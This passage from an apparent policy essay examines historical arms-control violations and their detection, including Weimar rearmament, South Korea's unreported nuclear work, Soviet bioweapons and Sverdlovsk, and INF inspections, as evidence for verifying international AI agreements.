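The most damaging report appeared abroad on December 3, 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* published an article by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, about the Junkers agreement, plans for poison gas plants in the Soviet Union and a Soviet ship that had sunk in the Baltic while carrying munitions to Germany. A second article three days later described a Junkers factory in Moscow that was to build 100 aircraft for German use. According to *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (McDonough 2024), the Social Democrats then learned that dockers in the port of Stettin had watched freighters bring in Russian shells for the army. The dockers admitted taking extra pay for promising to keep it secret.

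On December 16 the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann set out the evidence in parliament, where he had immunity from prosecution. Nationalist deputies called him a traitor and walked out. According to the Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926), Chancellor Wilhelm Marx declined to respond to the details because they concerned past events, and a Communist speaker denied that the army had any dealings with Russia. The Communists had strong reasons to attack the German army, but they also wanted to protect Moscow.

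The next day parliament brought down the government by 249 votes to 171. The vote is weak evidence that disclosure brought the government down, because the nationalists sided with the Social Democrats to win places in the next cabinet. *January 1927*, a chronicle by the historical association Weimarer Republik e.V., lists them among the parties that joined that cabinet six weeks later. The same association's *December 1926* attributes the Social Democrats' motion to a quarrel over coalition partners and doesn't mention Scheidemann's speech as a cause. It adds that Scheidemann turned moderate politicians, who also rejected the treaty, against his own party.

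The Allies did nothing in response. On December 11, eight days after Voigt's first article, the governments meeting in Geneva announced that the last control commission would leave Germany. It left on January 31, 1927, although Burns and Urquidi note that Germany was still not complying fully and that the two sides had yet to settle a dispute over fortresses on the eastern border. According to Time's *Momentous Transition*, the official reasoning was that Germany had disarmed enough for France to be safe, so the Allies might as well accept "the practical minimum". The French newspaper *Le Temps* wrote that controlling German militarism was now a task for "the forces of German democracy", though largely the same forces had agreed to rearm.

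By the mid-1920s the Allies knew about most of the violations and tolerated many of them, as Tscheu shows, so ignorance does not explain their decision. They were also able to enforce the treaty. In January 1925, after inspectors had made almost 800 visits and reported continuing violations, the Allies postponed their withdrawal from the Cologne zone of the Rhineland. Two years later they wanted reconciliation, and a newspaper article could not change that. The Foreign Office in Berlin worried mainly that French and British voters might force their governments to act, but the voters did not.

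The Allies also had some reason to be lenient. Burns and Urquidi judged that the secret violations up to 1932 added little to Germany's military strength, and that military attachés and intelligence officers detected them about as well as the commissions had. Germany rearmed on a far larger scale under Hitler, who suppressed the independent press in 1933. He announced an air force and conscription in 1935, so other countries did not need whistleblowers to learn of the rearmament.

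### South Korea's uranium and plutonium

South Korea's secret nuclear experiments began under military rule and ended under Kim Dae-jung, an elected president and former political prisoner. A safeguards agreement in force since 1975 required the country to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert such material to weapons. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes several kinds of work that the country had not reported. A bomb can be fueled by uranium enriched to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, or by plutonium, which reactors make from some of the other uranium in their fuel.

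| Dates | Unreported work | Quantity | Presidents at the time | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1981 | Chemical enrichment | 700 g of natural uranium oxide, barely enriched | Park Chung-hee, Choi Kyu-hah, Chun Doo-hwan | An IAEA question based on public information, 2004 |
| 1981–1982 | Irradiating uranium and separating plutonium | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, yielding about 0.7 g of plutonium | Chun Doo-hwan | IAEA samples from 1997 onwards |
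| 1980s | Making uranium metal | 154 kg | Chun Doo-hwan, Roh Tae-woo | IAEA inspections, 2004 |
| 1993–2000 | Laser experiments, with enrichment in 2000 | 200 mg, enriched to 10% on average and 77% at most | Kim Young-sam, Kim Dae-jung | South Korea's first declaration under wider IAEA rules, 2004 |

Chun's government controlled the press tightly, so the press's silence in the early 1980s is unsurprising. By 2000 South Korea had free elections and aggressive newspapers, but no journalist or informant appears in the IAEA's account of how the laser work became known.

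Laboratory analysis of samples exposed South Korea's plutonium experiment. In November 1997 inspectors found two particles of irradiated uranium with traces of plutonium in samples from a shielded cell beside a research reactor in Seoul. The IAEA treated the result with caution because the technique was new. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment the following March. In 1983 it had told the IAEA that the uranium assembly involved was unirradiated and that it had discarded it.

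The laser enrichment experiments came to light through a change in inspection rules. In December 2002 and April 2003, the IAEA asked to visit the laser centre of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, and South Korea refused both times. An additional protocol that took effect in February 2004 required fuller declarations and gave inspectors access to more places. The IAEA visited the centre in March, but South Korea would not allow samples before it had filed its declaration, and it continued to deny that the laser program used nuclear material. On August 23 it filed the declaration and admitted the enrichment. The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June. Whether or not that is true, officials had to choose that summer between admitting the experiments and signing a false declaration shortly before inspectors came to take samples.

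The IAEA learned of the oldest experiment partly through public information. It asked South Korea about chemical enrichment because of something it had found in open sources, which it did not identify, and South Korea then supplied the details. The source could have been a newspaper, but it could equally have been an old scientific paper.

South Korea also said that its government had neither known of nor authorised the experiments. Only the institute's president had approved the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists, so even a free press had few potential sources. If each scientist had an independent 1 percent chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would have done so between early 2000 and August 2004 was only about 47 percent. A scientist who saw the work as a technical exercise, as the institute apparently did, would have had no reason to tell anyone.

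The violations surprised foreign analysts, most of whom had assumed that South Korea gained too much from a clean reputation to risk it, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. The IAEA called the failures to report "a matter of serious concern", but the quantities were far below the kilograms needed for a bomb, and it saw no sign that the work had continued. Its board closed the discussion in November 2004. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) complained that Iran faced an open-ended investigation for comparable failures that same month. The IAEA also recorded that South Korea cooperated actively after confessing, giving inspectors access to its scientists, sites and dismantled equipment.

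### American biodefense research

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors or other system for checking compliance. On September 4, 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in *The New York Times*, revealed three secret projects in the United States. In the first, called Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. In the second, Pentagon experts assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy. In the third, which was still a plan, the Pentagon wanted to recreate a genetically modified anthrax strain, first made by Russian scientists, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

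The factory and the bomb had used only harmless substitutes for germs, and the bomb lacked a fuse. But the work was secret even from people who should have known about it. The Pentagon had not told the White House about the factory, and nobody had briefed President Bill Clinton on any of the projects.

Current and former officials disagreed over whether the CIA's copy of a Soviet germ bomb broke the treaty. One clause bans germs in types or quantities that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Another bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and makes no separate exception for protective work. The CIA's lawyers considered the copy lawful because the agency only wanted to learn what the Soviet weapon could do. A State Department official objected that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model, whatever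 the reason for building it.

Under the CIA's reading, whether building the bomb was a violation depends on the builder's purpose. The stricter reading prohibits building a weapon for any purpose, and Soviet engineers had certainly designed this one for war. That reading is much easier to verify, because an inspector can examine a bomb casing but not an intention. It would also forbid some research that a government might need to protect its soldiers. The anthrax plan is easier to defend, since testing a vaccine is clearly protective.

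The George W. Bush administration defended all three projects the day they became public. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) quotes the White House spokesman Ari Fleischer, who called the work "fully in accordance" with the convention. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former chief lawyer of the US arms control agency, called that a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, told Miller and colleagues that the research was "foolish, but not illegal". He thought the government should have done it openly, so that scientists and the public could examine it.

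Secrecy may also have affected the treaty itself. That summer the administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have made countries declare some of their defensive research sites and open them to inspectors. Unnamed administration officials told the reporters that a significant reason was to keep secret the projects that American newspapers later described in detail. Asked whether the rejection was connected to the projects, the Pentagon's spokeswoman said "Absolutely not", and argued that the draft would have made biodefense very hard.

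The article, published a week before the attacks of September 11, had little effect abroad. European governments stayed silent, although one European official told Brugger that the news would help other countries pass off doubtful work as defensive. Leonard said that marginal violations rarely become big issues unless a government takes them up for its own reasons.

Even so, the newspaper's report got the government to confirm the projects and defend its legal reasoning in public, where people who had helped to write and interpret the treaty could dispute it. No other institution could do that under this treaty. The newspaper could do it because officials had quarrelled over the projects, whereas Weimar Germany had few such dissenters in office. Some American officials had argued inside the government that the bomb was illegal, and others worried that Washington would protest loudly if a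 suspect country did the same.

### How long the secrets lasted

Secrets lasted for years in all three countries. Voigt's articles appeared nearly five years after the Junkers contract. Clear Vision began in 1997 and had ended by the time the public heard of it. South Korea's laser enrichment stayed hidden for four and a half years and its plutonium experiment for almost 22 years, including 17 after the country had begun to democratise.

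Protection for sources might have shortened some of these delays. The dockers in Stettin saw the shells come ashore, and their employer might have found it harder to buy their silence if they could have reported safely and had someone to report to. A soldier with access to the army's lists could have told Jacob whether the drowned men were really volunteers. Nearly all the American officials who described the secret projects did so anonymously, which protected them but left readers unable to judge who was speaking or why. In South Korea, protection would have helped only if one of a handful of scientists had thought there was something to report.

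The comparison also leaves out any violation that an open state has kept hidden to this day, so the true delays may be longer than these cases suggest.

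## The Soviet biological weapons program, hidden for about fifteen years

The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest historical evidence that a closed society can hide a large treaty violation for many years. The program employed tens of thousands of people and breached a treaty that the Soviet government had helped to write, yet nobody from its main organisation reached the West until 1989.

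### The convention and the decision to break it

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of germ weapons. The British draft would also have banned research on them and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 parties, but it still has no inspectors. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States was still accusing Russia of violating the convention in 2025.

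At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives six reasons for the decision, including that the program could very probably be kept secret. The earlier calculation about a hidden data center assumed that a closed society only makes an existing violation easier to miss. If Zilinskas is right, a closed society also makes violations more likely, because leaders who expect to get away with cheating have less reason to comply.

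Soviet leaders may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. President Richard Nixon had renounced germ weapons in 1969, and the government let American and foreign reporters watch the stocks being destroyed. But when a Soviet delegation toured the former weapons laboratories in 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The FBI and the US Army had also used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the American program continued in secret. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, doubts that the deception influenced the Soviet decision, but the episode shows that openness does not reassure a rival that distrusts what it is shown.

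### Biopreparat's cover and its compartments

The program had four main branches, in the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and in a new, nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Together they ran 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germ agents within a year if the government expected a major war.

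Biopreparat's cover was convincing because the Soviet Union had a large, legitimate industry that grew microbes for medicines and food supplements. The same fermenters can produce a vaccine or a weapon, so satellite photographs of a plant could not reveal its purpose. Western intelligence on the program was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only somewhat better in the 1980s, according to the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

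Inside the program, officials divided knowledge into compartments and required a special clearance, known as F, for access. Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions or how the military meant to use the weapons. Some information still spread within the program, because military scientists told Biopreparat colleagues part of what they knew while working together or relaxing.

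The scientists knew they were working on weapons. Those interviewed for the history had all attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security police, told them that the United States was developing germ weapons and that their country had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but the scientists had no independent newspaper in which to check the claim. A scientist who believed it would have had little reason to expose the program, even if doing so had been safe. The KGB used this false story to try to produce the kind of sincere approval that had kept many insiders quiet about rearmament in Weimar Germany.

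### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million east of the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The city was closed to foreigners, and the first public reports came from Russian émigrés in West Germany. A brief item in October 1979 mentioned a germ accident but gave no details. In January 1980 the émigré magazine *Possev* named the city and the month, and reported that an explosion at a military site had released a cloud of bacteria and killed about a thousand people.

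The reports prompted American intelligence analysts to re-examine satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that the analysts found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. They already had the images but did not know which ones were important until they heard the rumours.

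In March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation of the outbreak. Moscow replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, sold in breach of veterinary rules. Soviet journals supported this with a medical article and an account of the trial of two people who had sold such meat. The story matched what residents had seen at the time, when posters warned them against uninspected meat and officials burned it at checkpoints.

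The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime campaigner against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He was sceptical because the intelligence came mostly from second-hand accounts of what Soviet doctors had said, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. The US government lost further credibility when its claim that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia proved unsubstantiated.

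Soviet physicians who had treated the victims of the Sverdlovsk outbreak met Meselson in Moscow in 1986, and some of them toured the United States in 1988. They reported 96 cases, 64 of them fatal. Of the 96, 79 were intestinal and 17 affected the skin. They also showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, judged their account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. An editorial in the journal that published his article called the American evidence for Soviet treaty violations "largely discredited".

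This was an understandable mistake. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, which had recorded 35 outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. Meselson also asked for more autopsy data and interviews with survivors, and kept requesting permission to visit the city. The Western scientists were misled because they could question only the witnesses the Soviet government had sent.

### What the field study found

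By 1990 the Soviet press was freer, and Russian newspapers published interviews with Sverdlovsk physicians who doubted the meat story. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said the KGB had admitted a military cause. Meselson's team finally reached the city that June and returned in August 1993. The team included Olga Yampolskaya, one of the physicians from the 1986 meeting.

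*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the cases without hospital records, which local medical officials told the researchers the KGB had confiscated. The researchers used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, and the grave markers in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, as well as nine survivors or their relatives. They tabulated 77 patients, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived.

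The team then tried to work out where the patients had been when they were infected. It knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77. It mapped each person's probable daytime location in the week of April 2, then switched three who had worked elsewhere to their home addresses. This put 60 of the 66 in a narrow zone that began at Compound 19 and ran about four kilometres south to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

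The date comes from five patients who lived and worked outside the affected part of the city but attended military reserve classes at a base inside it, beginning on Monday, April 2. The city's airport records show that the wind blew along the line for most of that day, and at no other time between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness. For the rest of April, fewer than 2 percent of the readings showed wind from that direction.

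Two pathologists who had performed autopsies in 1979 still had notes on 42 of them, as well as preserved tissue. Their findings showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores, and *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarised these findings for defence specialists. *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, in The Moscow Times, quoted Meselson as calling the completed study "definitive proof".

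Outsiders could have obtained only some of this evidence earlier. The wind records came from an archive in Colorado, and the team bought a 1988 satellite photograph of the city from a commercial company. But the team couldn't use a month of wind readings without knowing which day mattered, and only the victims' families and colleagues could tell them. The graves, tissue and interviews became accessible after the country opened.

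The study also showed that people who had correctly identified the source were wrong about other details. The émigré magazine *Possev* had overstated the deaths about fifteenfold. American analysts had assumed that the later victims had eaten contaminated meat, because they thought inhaled anthrax killed within days. Some victims actually fell ill as much as six weeks after exposure. *Possev* had also reported an explosion, but people involved in the program later blamed the release on a missing filter.

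Even this study could not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the release weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, an amount that might have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons specialists thought the release must have weighed pounds. The study did not establish what Compound 19 had been doing, and people who had worked in the program were better placed to explain that.

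### Pasechnik, Alibek and the visits that followed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October, and Zilinskas dates it to March. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

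The American and British governments had suspected a violation for years. The British microbiologist David Kelly, who took part in all the later visits, wrote that they had an impressive catalogue of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get the attention of senior policymakers. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002) describes how President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, but Politburo documents obtained later prove that he knew about it.

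Gorbachev agreed to visits, and in January 1991 a British and American team inspected four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well. Long negotiations had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. They kept the inspectors out of some laboratories by claiming a quarantine, and said that certain milling machines were for grinding salt. At one institute, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

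Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's first deputy director for four years when he defected to the United States in 1992. He knew more about the organisation as a whole than Pasechnik did. He had also been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits and could confirm that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. He helped the inspectors judge what they had been told at the sites Pasechnik had identified.

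In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia promised access to its non-military biological sites at any time and, according to Leitenberg, to its military ones as well. Teams visited four non-military sites in late 1993 and early 1994. At three of them they found signs of a weapons program after 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. But two plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and the Russians would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up other sites.

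Companies in open countries also made inspection harder. Russia insisted on inspecting Western sites in return, and the drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted a Russian team only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the industry's anger contributed to the American rejection in 2001 of a draft inspection system for the convention.

The three governments never agreed on access to military laboratories. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for stalling, while Kelly also describes a lack of collective resolve. The last step in the negotiations was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote twenty years later. Russia now denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program and has made it a crime to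 disclose information about it.

### A rough disclosure rate

Pasechnik's defection allows a rough estimate of how often people in such a program talk. If about 30,000 people worked in the Soviet program for fifteen years before the first decisive defection, the rate was one disclosure per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, Melman's imagined missile program, which needed 40,000 person-years, would have had about an 8.5 percent chance of a leak. At the rate used earlier, one in ten thousand per worker per year, the chance was 98 percent.

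The estimate depends a lot on who is counted. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), Alibek told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and that Biopreparat made up over half of the program. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes to him an estimate of 70,000 people in total, including 40,000 at Biopreparat, of whom 9,000 were scientists and engineers. Many of the others may not have known what they were helping to make. Each row of the table uses a different count of Soviet insiders and applies the leak formula to 300 insiders who must keep a secret for ten years. The last count is invented, to show what would follow if very few people had understood the program.

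| Who could have disclosed the program | Person-years per disclosure | Chance that 300 such insiders leak within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 staff in the whole program | 1,050,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 staff | 450,000 | 0.7% |
| 9,000 scientists and engineers | 135,000 | 2.2% |
| 500 people (invented) | 7,500 | 33% |

Staff numbers also changed as the program grew, so multiplying a late figure by fifteen years probably overstates the person-years. A single case is weak evidence of the underlying rate. Even if the rate was constant and the figure of 30,000 staff was right, a first disclosure after 450,000 person-years is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about one per 120,000 person-years to one per 18 million.

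The rate of decisive disclosures probably wasn't constant, either. Pasechnik left in the last years of the Soviet Union, when the police state was weakening, and Alibek and others followed soon after. Nobody is known to have defected from Biopreparat in its first decade. But counting only decisive disclosures leaves out whoever told the émigré press about Sverdlovsk.

There is also no comparable figure for an open state. About 14 South Korean scientists kept their laser work secret for four and a half years, but that is only about 63 person-years, far too few to detect a rate of this size. The Soviet estimate therefore shows that a closed state can keep a very large secret for a long time, but not how much sooner the secret would have come out in an open state.

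### Closed society or missing inspectors?

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of what AI agreements could learn from earlier treaties, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) blame the convention's failure on its lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting by states. The Sverdlovsk case supports their view. By March 1980 the United States knew the city, the month and the suspected building, so it needed the right to send inspectors rather than another informant. Inspectors would have met frightened witnesses and missing records, but they could have read the gravestones and asked to see the tissue twelve years sooner. They might then have established that the spores came from a military site, though perhaps not why the spores were there.

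It is harder to blame the treaty for the concealment of the rest of the program. Without Pasechnik, inspectors would have had to choose among a great many ordinary-looking laboratories and drug factories. An openDemocracy article notes that a visit to a biotechnology plant may be inconclusive, because peaceful work needs much of the same equipment and the convention allows defensive research. The 1991 team could see through its hosts' explanations largely because a defector had already described the work.

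The American projects of the late 1990s offer a partial comparison. Reporters exposed them about four years after the first began, while the Soviet program stayed hidden for about fifteen. The same treaty applied to both countries and no inspectors visited either, so the difference is probably due to America's free press and officials willing to talk to it. But the American projects were few, small and arguably legal, so the comparison doesn't show how long the United States could have hidden a program like Biopreparat.

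A closed government can accept inspectors. By 1988, for example, Moscow was admitting Americans to missile sites under another treaty. Russia in the 1990s had a much freer press than the Soviet Union. Two senior defectors had described the biological weapons program, Russia's president had admitted the violation, and his government had agreed to visits, but the military still kept its laboratories shut. Although everyone could now see the refusal, Washington and London let the matter drop because they wanted other things from Moscow more.

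## Soviet missiles and radars, checked without a free press

Soviet missile silos and large radars were much harder to disguise than germ-weapons plants, which could look like vaccine plants from orbit. The United States checked Soviet compliance with agreements on silos and radars for years, with almost no help from the Soviet press. These agreements are the best historical evidence that outsiders can check a closed society's promises.

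The two governments took time to find limits that suited this kind of checking. In early 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, and both sides knew that inspectors could also spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

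### Satellites and the rules of 1972

Also in 1963, the Soviet Union stopped objecting to satellite photography. It had at first considered this as illegal as the flight of the American U-2 spy plane it shot down in 1960. It never explained the change. *Technology and politics*, a chapter on verification from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, suggests that Soviet officials had realised how useful their own satellites would be. The United States made acceptance easier by not admitting until 1978 that its satellites photographed Soviet territory.

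In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missile launchers and their defences against missiles. They relied on satellites and other "national technical means" to check both agreements. Under Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972), neither side could interfere with the other's technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" to impede them. But neither had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already had a roof could keep it. A joint commission would hear complaints.

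The agreements never defined national technical means, so neither side had to list its secret sensors, but the two sides could argue about which sensors the treaty protected. The worst arguments concerned telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. American antennas picked up these signals, and in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began encrypting them. The signals showed how heavy a load the missile could carry, which a later treaty limited, and helped to show its accuracy, which no treaty limited. According to SIPRI, hiding telemetry is much easier than hiding a large object from a satellite, which may be one reason governments accepted satellite photography more readily.

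### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new radars for early warning of a missile attack, but only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A large radar in the interior might also guide defensive missiles, and would take years to build. This restriction therefore gave each side time to notice if the other was preparing a nationwide defence.

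In July 1983 American analysts found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report, since declassified, places the radar about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and estimates that work had started two to two and a half years earlier. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the delay in detecting it to cloud and the long Arctic night. Even so, the analysts found the radar about three years before they expected its exterior to be finished.

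Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use that the rule on early-warning radars did not cover. The analysts could test this claim by comparing the radar with others they had photographed. Its antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of known Soviet early-warning radars, whereas the radars that managed Moscow's missile defences tilted at 25. It also pointed north-east across Siberia, where it would fill a gap in Soviet warning coverage. Some American officials feared it would direct a missile defence instead, but its location broke the rule even if it was only an early-warning radar.

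Soviet officials privately agreed. Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist in the Communist Party apparatus, wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. In 1987 a Swedish company published a commercial satellite photograph that supported the American charge (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1987). The Soviet government also let members of the US Congress tour the site that year. Construction stopped in October 1988. A year later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that a station the size of the Egyptian pyramids had been "an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Workers began dismantling it in the spring of 1990.

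Satellites found the radar without help from Soviet citizens, but the Soviet government took more than six years to admit the violation, and did so only after the country's politics had opened up. Gorbachev also wanted a treaty on long-range missiles, which the United States would not conclude while the radar stood.

The Soviet leaders must have known that satellites would see the radar. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet negotiators to explain why the leaders built it anyway. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had a brutal climate and no infrastructure, and the defence minister and General Staff preferred to save money. Almost certain detection did not deter them because they had a cover story and wrongly expected to avoid serious political trouble.

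### How the INF inspections worked

Satellites were less useful for monitoring mobile missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Trucks carried most of these missiles and could move them at night, so the two sides agreed to let inspectors in.

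The United States and the Soviet Union began by exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and related sites. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history (Harahan, 2019), counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. The lists included dimensions and weights, which an American team checked by measuring randomly chosen examples of each Soviet missile type.

Baseline inspections followed in July and August 1988, when American teams carried out 114 inspections in 60 days, covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. According to an excerpt from the official history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries' inspectors recorded 7,681 listed items. Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist on one of the first teams, was surprised that the Soviets "went out of their way to show us everything". Inspectors also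 watched the missiles being destroyed. The Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s, its main missile of this kind, in May 1991. By then the two countries had destroyed 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones.

After the baseline period, each side could make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, the team named its target only after landing, and its hosts then had nine hours to take it there. If the Americans had chosen at random among about 130 sites, each site would have had about a 15 percent chance of a visit in a given year. The treaty gave inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites.

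To catch new production, each country posted up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals, where a plant had assembled SS-20s and was still making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. The inspectors could not enter the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they stood at the gates around the clock, weighed and measured any rail car big enough to hold a banned missile, and scanned it to see the outline of what was inside. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07. Eight times a year the Americans could also have a canister opened, in case it held the wrong missile. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

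None of these steps required an engineer in Votkinsk to tell a foreigner anything. The Soviet government gave inspectors access to a factory gate there while keeping the city closed.

### What depended on Gorbachev

The United States had proposed on-site inspections for more than thirty years before the INF Treaty, and Moscow had nearly always refused. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), memoirs and Politburo accounts show that Soviet political leaders changed their minds in the mid-1980s. They concluded that the military was resisting inspection mainly to hide its waste and incompetence, and that the proposed visits would embarrass the generals without weakening the country.

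The treaty therefore required a leader willing to overrule the military, but not a free press. In 1987 the Soviet Union was still a one-party state, although newspapers had begun to print things they could not have printed five years earlier. The looser press and the acceptance of inspection are hard to separate, because both came from Gorbachev's belief that secrecy did the country more harm than good. The case shows that a closed state can accept intrusive inspection, but it is weak evidence that a government determined to stay closed would.

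Verification missed 72 SS-23s, a type of missile that the treaty later banned, which the Soviet Union had given to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany in 1985. American inspectors visited Soviet bases in two of these countries without learning of the missiles. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that Washington found out in March 1990 from an East German news report, a few months after communist rule had collapsed there. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), Moscow argued that it had broken no rule because it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty and the recipients were not parties to it. The Americans called this bad faith, since the Soviet Union was supposed to have declared and destroyed all its SS-23s.

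Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, thought the United States would have stayed "totally in the dark" if Eastern Europe had not opened up. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, was arguing against the verifiability of arms treaties in general, but his figures also suggest that satellites alone are not enough. In 1988 the Pentagon had publicly put the number of SS-23s at more than 75. Moscow then declared 239, and the Americans learned of most of them from that declaration. The 72 that Moscow did not declare were nearly a quarter of the SS-23s that eventually came to light, but only about 4 percent of all Soviet missiles within the range the treaty covered.

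### A missile that differed only in range

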